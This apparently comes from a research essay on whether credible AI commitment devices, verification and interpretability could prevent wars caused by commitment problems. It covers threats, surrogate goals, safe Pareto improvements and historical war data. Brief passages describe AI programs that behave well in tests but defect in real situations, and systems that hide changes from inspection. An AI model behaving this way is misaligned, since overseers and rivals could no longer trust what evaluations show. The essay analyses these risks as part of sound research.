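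The theorem has other demanding assumptions. The sides must agree on how likely each possible secret was to begin with, they must trust a shared source of random numbers, and each device must respond correctly to the others. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the necessary transparency and commitment ability. They also show that ordinary programs could approximate the devices by simulating each other, though this would leave them slightly exploitable. If each program cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, a cheater can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

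### Mechanisms that AI agents might use

The theorems leave open where the commitment devices would come from. Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys the possibilities for a world with several powerful AI systems and no authority above them. Leskelä looks for mechanisms that can express many kinds of commitment, work across different AI designs and require few resources relative to what they make possible, but finds none that clearly does all three.

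Transparent design, in which agents are simple enough inside for others to read their goals and decision rules, is the mechanism closest to program equilibrium. An agent made of separate modules might be easier to check, but Leskelä doubts that anyone could separate the parts of an effective agent's reasoning well enough to rule out hidden betrayal.

If agents cannot read each other, they could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them, designed only to judge whether a commitment is sincere. They could be fairly confident that none of them had secretly biased it, because all of them would have taken part in building it. The arbitrator would have to keep growing as they grew, and they would have to pay for it. In the running example, war would destroy 0.2 per period, so if the arbitrator cost more than that, there would be no settlement that both sides preferred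 to fighting.

A less demanding option is a network of trust. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of their shared history, A and C can verify their agreements through B. This extends existing trust, but someone has to create the first links, and a record of kept promises may not be enough to create them. Leskelä argues that when stakes rise over time, most agents would behave honestly while the stakes are low, whatever they planned to do later.

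An agent could also set up an automatic device simple enough for outsiders to understand. Leskelä's example is the Soviet system that could apparently launch a nuclear retaliation from sensor readings with little human involvement. The Soviet government told outsiders little about the system, which limited its value as a deterrent. Such devices can carry out a threat, but they cannot represent the terms of a complicated agreement, and they react badly to events their designers did not foresee. Weather anomalies, for example, have contributed to near-launches of nuclear weapons.

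Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes how rival AI systems might bind themselves to a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. Both sides could watch the successor's training from the start, which is easier than inspecting a rival that has already been trained. If the successor then controlled both sides' forces, a power shift between the original parties would no longer matter, because neither could use its new strength independently. But the handover would be dangerous, because the first side to give up its forces would be exposed until the other followed. Transferring control in small steps might help, as it does in Fearon's model of territorial concessions.

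The mechanisms suit different commitment problems. The assessments in the table apply the bargaining models' logic to each of them.

| Mechanism | Preventive war | Pre-emptive war | Bargaining over sources of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Prevents it if the inspected program still governs the rising side once it is strong | Prevents it if the program holds through the crisis | Same condition as for preventive war |
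| Shared arbitrator | Prevents it if the arbitrator stays well ahead of the rising side | Helps only if it can report before either side could strike | Helps if it can judge how the recipient will use its gains |
| Network of trust | Unlikely to help, because a large shift makes betrayal more tempting | May calm a crisis between parties with a trusted link | May support small transfers |
| Automatic device | Rarely helps, because simple rules cannot cover years of restraint | Prevents it if certain retaliation removes the gain from striking first | May help if it can disable the transferred asset |
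| Treaty-bound successor | Prevents it if the successor controls both sides' forces | Prevents it after the handover, but the handover may invite an attack | Same condition as for preventive war |

Preventive war is the hardest of the three to prevent in this way, because the commitment has to hold after the party that made it has grown stronger. Leskelä expects that, except with automatic devices, promises to cooperate will usually be easier to make credible than threats, because verification usually needs the other party's help and the target of a threat has little reason to give it.

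### Whether the inspected code is the code that will act

Clifton suggests that AI systems could let their rivals inspect copies of them. But DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that a rival would need to know that the copy was genuine and that the original would keep behaving like the copy.

The problem of verifying which AI model is running already arises in ordinary commerce. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a customer who uses a model through another company's servers cannot know whether the company is running the model it claims or a modified or substituted one. Cryptography can provide proof, but full proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). The method proposed in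 that paper checks samples of the computation and takes milliseconds, but gives a weaker, statistical assurance.

Another approach uses trusted hardware: processors that can issue a signed statement of what they have run. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that links a model to its score on a safety audit and to each answer it later gives. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the developer can keep the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) secret. A server whose code anyone can read computes a fingerprint of the weights, and an auditor certifies the properties of the model with that fingerprint. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also confirms which private inputs a model used without revealing them. This is close to a proposal by DiGiovanni and Clifton, in which copies of two agents inspect each other inside a sealed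 box that deletes its contents if either copy tries to send out forbidden information.

These tools can establish which model produced an answer on a particular machine. But a promise not to attack depends on A's army taking orders only from that machine and on A having no other model elsewhere, and the tools cannot establish either.

But B does not need to be certain that A's commitment is genuine. In the earlier example, B gets 0.56 per period by attacking now, or 0.44 if it waits and A breaks its promise. If A offers 0.66, which splits the surplus equally, a patient B should accept if it thinks the commitment is more than about 55% likely to be genuine. If A offers the whole surplus, 37.5% is enough. However, a deceptive A would make the same generous offer, so B has to get its confidence from inspection.

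### Whether anyone can read a neural network

Even a genuine copy is of limited use if B cannot predict what it will do. The programs in the theorems are a few lines long, but a large AI model is a neural network with billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand. Levine says that current training methods produce systems whose reasoning even their engineers often cannot follow, except by reading the text a system writes while working through a problem.

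Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this work, reports that the explanations are often incomplete, so it is hard to tell whether a mechanism is the only one behind a behaviour or one of several. The methods also scale poorly to large models and complex behaviour, and researchers who find a mechanism may still be unable to control it.

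Explanations can also be unstable. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied simpler networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a language model and make its features readable. In five families of small, openly available models, changes to the input that barely affected its meaning could change which features dominated, and therefore the explanation. A rival that relied on such an explanation could conclude that a system was committed to peace when a slightly different situation would have led to another conclusion. Ladner and Althoff also calculated a guaranteed limit on how far the stand-in can depart from the original, and found that training the stand-in differently made this limit much tighter. This is progress toward the kind of assurance a treaty would need, but it is still far from a guarantee of how a system would act in a war.

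B could instead run the copy in simulated crises and watch what it does. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the possible outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing doesn't rule out such a swap if the program can tell a test from the real situation, because it can then cooperate in every test and defect when it matters. DiGiovanni and Clifton guard against this by hiding from each program whether it is in a simulation. That would be difficult in preventive war, because the situation that matters is one in which A is already strong enough to win, and A may be able to confirm this in ways that no simulation can imitate.

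Partial transparency can still help. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight types of program in which the more successful types became more common. Cooperation generally increased as the programs received better information about each other, except in some narrow ranges where information was poor. The programs were short, and the researchers had proved how nearly all of them would behave. The result therefore suggests that more transparency tends to help, but we can infer little from it about how much rival AI systems would need. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has begun testing language models in games of this kind.

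Leskelä adds that AI systems with different designs and training might understand each other less well than people understand each other, since all people share an evolutionary history and evolved to cooperate. More advanced systems might later redesign themselves to be more transparent, because this would let them make profitable agreements. But a system could have secretly changed something in its surroundings before the redesign, and inspecting its new design would not reveal this.

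### Limits of computation and the problem of timing

Proof and simulation both take computing power. Two programs that search for proofs of each other's cooperation will cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, but Levine lists the necessary length as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues find that proving that another program's search has failed can take more effort than the search itself, so the outcome for some pairs of short programs is still unknown. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* finds a wide range of possible equilibria even when payoffs shrink as programs take longer to decide. Clifton thinks the limits could be fundamental for very complex AI systems, if the only way to learn how willing one is to fight is to simulate it in many situations, using a lot of computing power.

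Clifton argues that early AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design trustworthy successors or examine a rival's internal workings. They would then be little better than people at solving commitment problems. Even systems that could make themselves transparent might delay, because a rival could get ahead while they spent time and resources on it. Leskelä also expects early systems to be poor at commitment, even if they are capable in other ways.

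This is a serious problem for the hope that AI will prevent preventive wars, because AI could start shifting power rapidly before the systems involved can make credible promises. That order is not certain, since trusted hardware and cryptographic checks already exist, and states could use them without waiting for AI systems that understand each other. But these tools mainly identify a model, and the ability to predict what it will do is further off.

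### Causes of conflict that would remain

According to Clifton, costly conflict between rational agents is caused by private information that they cannot or will not disclose, an inability to commit to peace, or miscoordination, apart from a few unlikely cases. Perfect commitment ability would remove the inability to commit to peace, and would also remove the private information problem if the agents could verify what they disclose, but it would not remove miscoordination.

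Incompatible commitments are the main example of miscoordination. Suppose A binds itself to fight unless it gets at least 0.40 of the territory, and B binds itself to fight unless it gets at least 0.62. Either side would do better to meet the other's demand than to fight, but the two demands add up to 1.02, more than the whole territory. Each side may have chosen sensibly given what it expected the other to demand, and more reliable commitment devices would only make the war more certain. Clifton also warns that greater credibility could encourage more threats.

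Conditional commitments could reduce this danger. Two agents could agree in advance that if their first demands conflict, they will use a second bargaining procedure, and a third if that fails. They would still need compatible ideas about the fallbacks, and each would have to adopt those procedures before binding itself to a rigid demand.

In some unlikely cases, agents might settle into a bad equilibrium when a better one is available, or an agent might refuse to use a cooperative program because it fears its opponent will punish cooperative programs in particular.

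Finally, some agents may want conflict. Clifton considers it unlikely that a party would rather harm the other than accept any settlement, but thinks that milder preferences of this kind, such as some spite, would make every other cause of conflict more dangerous. In the running example, spite does this by narrowing the bargaining range. The range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.12 if each side values a loss to the other at a quarter of an equal gain to itself, and to about 0.07 if each values it at half.

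AI systems could acquire such preferences in training. If developers select the systems that score highest relative to their opponents, a system can succeed by giving up some of its own score to lower an opponent's by more. Systems that learn from human behaviour might also pick up biases toward conflict that people would reject on reflection. Clifton proposes that developers identify and remove training environments that reward spite, when this wouldn't make their systems less competitive.

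## Theory of threats: the conflict that commitment ability could add

A program that holds a rising state to a promise of restraint could just as well hold it to a threat, such as wrecking a neighbour's power grid unless the neighbour gives up a province. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) therefore calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use".

Devices that enforced only promises would not fully avoid the problem, because extortion often needs a promise too. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A victim has little reason to pay a criminal who may leave the files locked anyway, so the attack works better if the criminal can credibly commit to unlocking them. The victim would want that promise enforced, so even a device that enforced promises only at the recipient's request would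 help the criminal.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

More credible threats need not lead to more fighting. Schelling's essay on bargaining (reprinted 1980) points out that a threatener wins the concession by making the threat, not by carrying it out. If the target knows that the threatener will certainly act and how much damage would follow, it gives in whenever the demand would hurt it less than the punishment. With full information, threateners therefore punish less often when punishment is more certain to follow a refusal.

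Some of these threats benefit both sides. A state that threatens to fight if attacked may prevent a war that neither side wants, and an alliance extends the same threat to attacks on an ally. In the earlier example of a moderate power shift, B could avoid a preventive war by binding itself to fight later if A demanded too much.

Other threats are extortion. If a state hands over 0.3 of its territory to avoid a punishment, the threatener gains what the state loses. Nobody fights, so this harm is not included in n, the measure of new conflict, and an assessment of commitment ability has to count it separately. Successful extortion also gives others a reason to invest in threats and in defences against them.

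The harm is likely to be greatest when only some parties can bind themselves. Schelling imagines a society where some members belong to a cult whose oath, "cross my heart", is absolutely binding. Cult members can make final offers to outsiders, who can't credibly do the same. Schelling's reasoning suggests that if a few states or companies acquired AI commitment devices well before the rest, they could secure very unequal settlements with little fighting.

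### When the threatener misjudges the target

Fighting becomes possible when the threatener does not know how much the target would concede to avoid war. The threatener wants the largest concession it can get without a war, but Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that larger demands carry a greater risk of war.

Suppose a vulnerable target would lose 0.6 from a punishment, a well-protected target would lose 0.3, and the threatener would lose 0.1 by inflicting it. The threatener thinks the target is 70% likely to be vulnerable. If the threatener cannot commit to punishing a refusal, it would not carry out the threat, so the target ignores it. If it can commit, it can demand just under 0.3, which either kind of target would concede, or just under 0.6, which only a vulnerable target would concede. The larger demand is worth about 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39 on average, compared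 with about 0.3 for the smaller one, so the threatener makes the larger demand. In the 30% of cases where the target is well protected, it refuses and is punished.

If the commitment held only half the time, the threatener would have to halve its demand, and the chance of conflict would be 15%. In this example, the chance of conflict keeps rising as credibility increases, up to and including perfect credibility.

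Verification could prevent this kind of fighting by giving the threatener better information, but it could also make extortion more profitable. A threatener that could see the target's defences would demand 0.3 from a well-protected target and 0.6 from a poorly protected one, and every target would concede. The targets would be no better off, since a well-protected target loses 0.3 whether it refuses or concedes. The threatener's average gain would rise from 0.39 to 0.51.

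Stronger commitment devices could also make mistakes harder to correct. Schelling notes that once a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment, although they may disagree about how. Human commitments are often ambiguous enough to allow this, but a threatener who wants to be believed has to remove the ambiguity in advance. Hammond and colleagues warn that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives threateners a reason to hand the decision to AI. Even when humans can intervene, they may not correct a mistake. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

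Schelling suggests dividing a threat into small steps. A donor that threatens to cut foreign aid slightly after each misuse of funds is easier to believe than one that threatens to end all aid, and the first few cuts show the recipient that misuse has consequences without doing much damage. A threatener that had misjudged its target would also find out with little loss. The method requires a punishment that can be divided, which rules out many military threats.

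### When both sides bind themselves

Fighting can also start when both sides make incompatible commitments. In a society where everyone could swear Schelling's oath, and everyone knew what the others would accept, the first person to make an offer would win. But if people bargained by letter, and the oath bound each writer on signing, two letters could cross in the post and commit the writers to terms that could not both be met.

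DiGiovanni describes a modern equivalent in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. In this scenario, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

This example shows how the danger depends on the reliability of commitments. Two sides are dividing a prize worth 1. Each decides whether to try to commit itself to demanding 0.8, without seeing the other's choice. Each attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one side ends up committed, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. If neither does, each gets 0.5. If both do, they fight and get nothing.

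If its rival does not try, a side can raise its expected share from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.3q by trying. If the rival does try, holding back gives 0.5 − 0.3q and trying gives 0.5 − 0.5q². Trying is better in both cases as long as q is below 0.6, so both sides try, although each would do better if neither did. The chance of conflict is q², which rises to 0.36 as q approaches 0.6.

When q, the chance that an attempt to commit succeeds, is above 0.6, trying against a rival who is also trying is too likely to end in a fight to be worthwhile. In some equilibria, only one side tries and no conflict occurs. In another, each side tries with probability 0.6/q. Each side then ends up bound with probability 0.6, however large q is, so the chance that both are bound and fight stays at 0.36.

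| Chance that an attempt holds (q) | What the sides do | Chance of conflict | Expected shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Both try | 0.04 | 0.48 each |
| 0.4 | Both try | 0.16 | 0.42 each |
| Just below 0.6 | Both try | 0.36 | 0.32 each |
| 0.8 | Only one tries | 0 | 0.74 and 0.26 |
| 0.8 | Each tries with probability 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.32 each |
| 1 | Only one tries | 0 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| 1 | Each tries with probability 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.32 each |

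*Illustration: each side can try to bind itself to demanding 0.8 of a prize worth 1.*

So a partial improvement in credibility can do harm that full credibility might not. Whether full credibility avoids the harm depends on how the sides learn which of them should hold back. If each could see the other's commitment immediately, whoever moved second would give way. Faster verification may therefore matter as much as stronger commitment, though it would also reward committing first, perhaps before learning enough about the other side.

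### What the formal models add

The illustration fixes the demand at 0.8, but real bargainers choose how much to demand. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) was the first to model this choice formally. In his model, two sides decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and how much to demand. If their demands conflict, each side learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. Each then either stands firm or accepts the other's offer.

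*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises Crawford's result, which resembles the illustration. When a high cost of backing down is unlikely enough, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement. When a high cost is likely, equilibria without disagreement typically exist. Both sides are tempted to make weak commitments because each expects the other's to fail. Such commitments rarely lead to disagreement, since two independent attempts that each hold 10% of the time both hold only 1% of the time.

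Dutta's version of Crawford's model has the same payoffs as the illustration but lets the sides choose their demands. For any q between 0 and 1, Dutta finds an equilibrium in which both sides demand (1 + q)/2 and the chance of conflict is q². At q = 0.6, each side demands 0.8 and the chance of conflict is 36%, as in the illustration. At q = 0.9, each side demands 0.95 and the chance of conflict is 81%. Highly credible commitments can therefore lead to either peaceful or very destructive outcomes, depending on what each side expects of the other.

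Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's 2008 model gives an even more pessimistic result. Each bargainer uses a device that forces them to stand firm with a fixed probability q and to back down otherwise. Both sides demand the whole prize, so the chance of conflict is q² for every q below 1. In the illustration, both sides keep trying to commit until q reaches 2z − 1, where z is the demand. If z is the whole prize, that threshold is 1, so they keep trying at every q below 1. When attempts never fail and carry a small cost, one side can take everything without a fight, but an outcome with a high chance of conflict is also possible. A later paper, *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, notes that the original result applies when the sides can attempt commitments only before negotiations begin.

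Dutta objects that the 2008 model produces disagreement too easily because it assumes that a commitment device's chance of holding does not depend on how much its owner demands. When a leader risks losing voters by backing down, for example, a rival can make retreat easier or harder by offering more or less. A greedy demand then makes the other side more likely to stand firm, which discourages such demands. Dutta allows the cost of backing down to take any value and lets both sides learn both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. Disagreement disappears if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and sufficiently likely to be high.

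Which of these assumptions fits AI better depends on the type of commitment. A commitment that rests on reputation fits Dutta's model fairly well. A program locked into secure hardware seems closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's, since a bug or a break-in may make it fail whatever its owner has demanded. If so, AI could produce the more dangerous kind of commitment. However, people may be less aggressive than these models assume. In an experiment in Chlass and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), participants exploited binding commitments less than theory predicted.

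Commitments that expire would limit the damage. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen 2014), the two sides first commit to incompatible offers, then agree once one of the commitments lapses. They lose time instead of the whole prize, and the faster commitments lapse, the more equal the agreement is. But a promise not to exploit a power shift has to last. This suggests designing commitment devices that can hold a party to restraint for decades but to a demand only briefly.

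The number of parties matters too. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that if an agreement needs everyone's consent, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if commitments are reliable enough and the parties few enough. If a majority can decide, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out a party that demands too much. A treaty usually binds only the states that consent to it, so an AI treaty among many states would be closer to the case where everyone must consent.

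### Why small gains in credibility could do harm

Clifton draws a similar conclusion about AI design. Even if perfect commitment and disclosure would end the conflicts caused by their absence, marginal improvements could make these conflicts worse. More credible commitments could "embolden actors" to commit to threats more often, which could increase the total loss from conflict.

Promises and threats also differ in how much credibility they need. In the running example of preventive war, a promise with a 30% chance of holding would not stop B from attacking, even if A offered the whole surplus. In the illustration above, demands that hold 30% of the time already create a 9% chance of conflict. These examples are too simple to forecast real rates of conflict, but they suggest that better commitment could do harm before it does good. If Schelling was right that most human methods of commitment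 are ambiguous or unsure, the first AI commitment devices may raise credibility from low to moderate.

### Conditional demands and refusing threats

One way to avoid a fight is for both sides to make their demands conditional. In the illustration, each side could commit to demanding 0.8, with two exceptions. It would accept an equal split if the other side had made the same conditional demand, and give way if the other side's demand was unconditional.

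DiGiovanni explains why the sides might not adopt them. If A's device gives way to an unconditional demand, B can get 0.8 by making one. A can reason the same way about B, and if both choose unconditional demands, they fight. With perfectly reliable devices, the choice between a conditional and an unconditional demand has the same payoffs as the original choice between holding back and trying. The equilibrium in which both sides randomise still has a 36% chance of conflict.

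A target can instead bind itself to refuse threats. In the example of the misjudged target, a threatener certain that the target would refuse would expect only to lose 0.1 by punishing it, and so would not make the threat. Commitment ability therefore helps targets as well as threateners. Schelling lists several ways to become immune to threats, such as sharing the potential loss with others, making oneself unreachable, or giving negotiators no authority to discuss the subject. For instance, delegates who may discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars cannot respond to a threat about another tariff.

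Refusal prevents a threat only if the threatener knows about it before committing. If both sides have already committed, the threatener will carry out the punishment. Hammond and colleagues note that a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists may sacrifice some lives to build a reputation that saves more later. A refuser also has to distinguish extortion from hard bargaining. When B insists on 0.56 of the territory because it could win that much by fighting, A gains nothing by treating the demand as blackmail. If the two sides disagree about what counts as a threat, their commitments to refuse threats may be incompatible.

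A less rigid policy is to refuse unfair demands only some of the time. Clifton mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for bargaining between parties with different ideas of fairness, in which a side accepts an unfair demand just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. If one side thinks 0.5 is fair and the other demands 0.8, the first accepts slightly less than 62.5% of the time, so the demand brings the other side a little under 0.5 on average. This removes the incentive to exaggerate and still lets parties who sincerely disagree reach agreement often, though some conflict between them remains.

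### Making failed bargaining less destructive

A more recent approach accepts that bargaining may fail and tries to reduce the damage. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea for people who send representatives, such as AI systems, to bargain for them. The people jointly tell their representatives to consider only some of the available actions and to value outcomes differently than the people themselves do. This is meant to guarantee that nobody does worse than under ordinary instructions, without anyone having to predict how the representatives will play.

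An early version of the idea is a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. A developer could design an AI system to respond to threats of some harmless act as it would to threats against what its owner values. Clifton's example of a harmless act is simulating clouds. A threatener can then extract as much by threatening to simulate clouds as by threatening people, and nobody is hurt if bargaining fails. DiGiovanni proposes making the system care slightly more about the surrogate, so that threateners prefer to target it. A surrogate goal reduces the damage from failed threats but not the losses from successful extortion, because the system concedes as much as before.

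The parties could also agree that if bargaining fails, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni cites single combat as a historical precedent. As with Powell's lottery, this works only if the loser cannot reject the result.

A third form leaves each side's demand unchanged and adds a fallback clause that applies only if the other side has adopted the same kind of clause. In DiGiovanni's example, A demands half the influence over a future AI system's values, while B demands 80% and threatens to trigger a doomsday device. If both have the clause, they still fail to agree, but they compete for control without the device. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024), by DiGiovanni and colleagues, shows that under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each prefers to use such a clause. Under similar conditions, each can secure at least the lowest payoff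 it would get in any efficient outcome. In the illustration this is 0.2, the same as it would get by conceding to the other side's demand.

A fallback can backfire if the sides demand more because they know it exists. Suppose that two conflicting commitments in the illustration leave each side with 0.2 instead of nothing. At q = 0.5, both sides try to commit with or without the fallback, and it raises each side's expected share from 0.375 to 0.425. But at q = 0.9, the fallback makes trying the better choice whatever the other side does. Both sides then always try, and they need the fallback 81% of the time. Each expects about 0.26, compared with 0.32 without the fallback, when they randomise whether to try.

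DiGiovanni therefore considers conditions on each side's original demands. Under one condition, a side's demand should not depend on whether the other side takes part in the arrangement. Under a stricter one, the demand should be what the side would have chosen if it had known in advance that the other would not take part. The illustration at q = 0.9 violates the stricter condition, though DiGiovanni regards it as an open question whether that condition is necessary.

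The agenda lists three further assumptions behind the 2024 results. The parties choose their commitments independently, although unpublished work suggests this may not be essential. A party that offers a fallback must not expect the offer to make rivals who reject the arrangement bargain harder against it. And each party must be able to verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. Verification may be the hardest to achieve, because large neural networks are hard to predict.

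Some versions may need less transparency. If a developer gives an AI system a surrogate goal and leaves all the bargaining to it, a rival may need to verify only the change of goal. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can check afterwards, such as disarmament. Such commitments would suit states that can count each other's weapons but cannot read each other's code.

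DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier decisions could prevent it. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid its AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. An early commitment to a rigid demand could also rule out a better arrangement later. Surrogate goals may work only if the parties adopt them before making other commitments, because a party that sets its demands first, expecting to be shielded from the consequences, has less reason to keep them moderate.

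## The historical record: commitment problems and binding agreements in past wars

A few wars account for most battle deaths, so commitment problems may have caused a very different share of deaths than of wars. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) studied 103 wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, each with at least a thousand battle deaths. The average war killed about 243,000 soldiers, but the median war killed 8,600. About one war in ten both lasted more than a year and had a high rate of deaths, and these wars caused 86% of all battle deaths. Any estimate of s, the share of expected loss that comes from commitment problems, therefore depends mainly on the causes of about ten wars.

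### Counting motives

In *The Past and Future of War* (2010), Lebow reports a count of motives for starting wars that also underlies his book *Why Nations Fight*. He listed 94 wars between 1648 and 2008 in which at least one side was a dominant, great or rising power, and used histories and documents to decide who started each war and why. Some initiators had several motives, so he counted 107 in all. Standing, meaning a state's rank relative to others, accounts for 58% of them, security for 18%, revenge for 10%, and material interest and a residual category for 7% each.

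The security category includes preventive and pre-emptive wars, but also wars to preserve territory, independence or a regime. On Lebow's coding, fear of decline or of a first strike can therefore explain at most about a fifth of the wars he coded. But s could be higher, because Lebow coded what states wanted from war, and a commitment problem can also be why a state with another motive could not get something as good without fighting. For example, a state that fought to regain a lost province, which Lebow would usually code as revenge, might have accepted the peaceful return of part of it if its rival's promises had been reliable.

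His findings about standing do give a reason to expect less from more credible promises. He argues that leaders win honour by facing danger, so a concession may not give them the honour that a war would. In his account of July 1914, the Austrian emperor and his chief of staff wanted war with Serbia whatever the consequences, and the German Kaiser saw the crisis as a duel in which he was the emperor's second. If he is right, even a perfectly binding Serbian promise would not have satisfied them.

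It is hard to judge from Lebow's count how common such wars are, because he assigned the motives himself while testing his own theory that standing is the main cause of war. He tried to correct for this by favouring other motives in doubtful cases, and for 1914 he gave security equal weight although he thought standing mattered more. Historians have argued about that war for decades, and Baliga and Sjöström cite the debate as an example of how hard it is to discern motives. They contrast Fritz Fischer's argument that Germany wanted territorial and commercial expansion with the view that each power feared its enemy would strike first.

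Lebow's sample also leaves out wars between lesser powers, so it omits two of Weisiger's main examples of commitment problems, the Paraguayan War of the 1860s and the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s.

Lebow also finds that dominant powers started 21 wars, none of them against a rising power, which seems to count against preventive war as an explanation. But he lists no dominant power between 1815 and 1917, so the finding has no bearing on Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. It also doesn't cover Germany's 1941 attack on the Soviet Union, which he lists as a rising power, because he classes Germany as a great power rather than a dominant one.

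### Measuring shifts in power

Weisiger measured how far the two sides' relative capabilities had changed in the ten years before each war, using an index of military, population and industrial data. He took a large change as a sign that one side feared decline, rather than assigning a cause to every war. Temporary changes also count. For example, after the 1979 revolution weakened Iran's army, Iraq was stronger but could expect its advantage to fade.

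| | After a small power shift | After a large power shift |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of war | Under 2 months | About 6 months |
| Wars lasting more than a year | About 6% | More than a third |
| Wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths | Well under 1% | About 10% |
| Wars ending in conquest | Just over 5% | More than 50% |

*Weisiger's estimates for wars at the tenth and ninetieth percentiles of prior power shift, with other factors held at typical values.*

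This pattern fits the theory. A side that fights to prevent its own decline usually needs a very large victory, so it is reluctant to settle for a small one. It also has reason to take military risks, which can bring a quick conquest or, if the first attack fails, a long war.

Without statistical controls for factors such as terrain, wars after large shifts are still more destructive, but the difference is not statistically significant. The measure also misclassifies some wars. It is low for the Crimean War because the Russian conquest of Constantinople that the British feared had not yet happened. It is high for the war between Vietnam and Cambodia, where Weisiger found no clear evidence that anyone feared decline.

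A sample that includes only wars cannot show how often power shifts lead to war, because it leaves out the shifts that passed peacefully. According to Lebow, the great powers usually accepted successful newcomers as equals, including Germany after unification, the United States around 1900 and Japan after it defeated Russia. Some of those shifts may have created commitment problems that the states solved, and a list of wars would omit these cases.

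Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tested whether expected shifts in power make war more likely to start. The theory concerns what leaders expect, so they built a statistical model to predict each state's future power instead of relying on observed power. They found that when a state is expected to become more likely to win a war, another state is more likely to start one against it. This supports the preventive-war hypothesis more directly than Weisiger's result does. But the increase in risk is not enough to calculate the share of wars that expected shifts cause, because that share also depends on how often large shifts occur and on what else causes war.

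*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) combines a formal model with data on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992. In the model, unlikely but extreme power shifts are the most dangerous. Higher interest rates on government debt also make war more likely in the model, and the historical data support this second result. One possible reason is that high rates make it harder for a rising state to borrow money to compensate its rival in advance, as Gartzke suggests.

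### From causes to preventable wars

Weisiger's argument, taken at face value, implies that s is very high. He holds that wars caused by private information can be long or intense but not both, because heavy fighting soon shows which side is stronger. He says the same of wars that leaders fight for their own benefit, because heavy losses make it harder to persuade the public that the war is worthwhile. That leaves commitment problems to explain the wars that were both long and intense, which caused 86% of battle deaths. But s includes only the wars that perfectly binding promises would have prevented, and a war can involve a commitment problem even if no available promise would have stopped it.

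The Paraguayan War was probably preventable in this sense. Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, feared that Argentina and Brazil would work together to partition his country, and he attacked before they could. The war probably killed more than half of Paraguay's people. Brazil could have ended Paraguay's independence after its victory but did not, so Brazil would have given up little by making a binding promise to respect that independence. A promise from Argentina would have been harder to get, because Argentina seems to have wanted to annex Paraguay.

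Weisiger finds that the target of a preventive attack often had no intention of doing what the attacker feared. Such a target concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature rather than afraid, and will break any peace. It may then refuse to negotiate at all. Weisiger calls this a dispositional commitment problem, and thinks it explains why the Allies demanded unconditional surrender in the Second World War. If he is right, a promise made before the war could be worth far more than the same promise made after the first attack, when neither side can believe the other.

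Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union is a much harder case. Weisiger traces Hitler's fear of national decline mainly to his ideology, and Hitler wanted to annex much of European Russia. It is hard to think of a Soviet promise that would have satisfied him. Weisiger still counts the war as a commitment problem, while Lebow puts Hitler's wars of aggression in his residual category because he thinks they defy rational explanation. So many soldiers died in this war that reclassifying it alone would change an estimate of s considerably.

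### Two cases that fit more than one explanation

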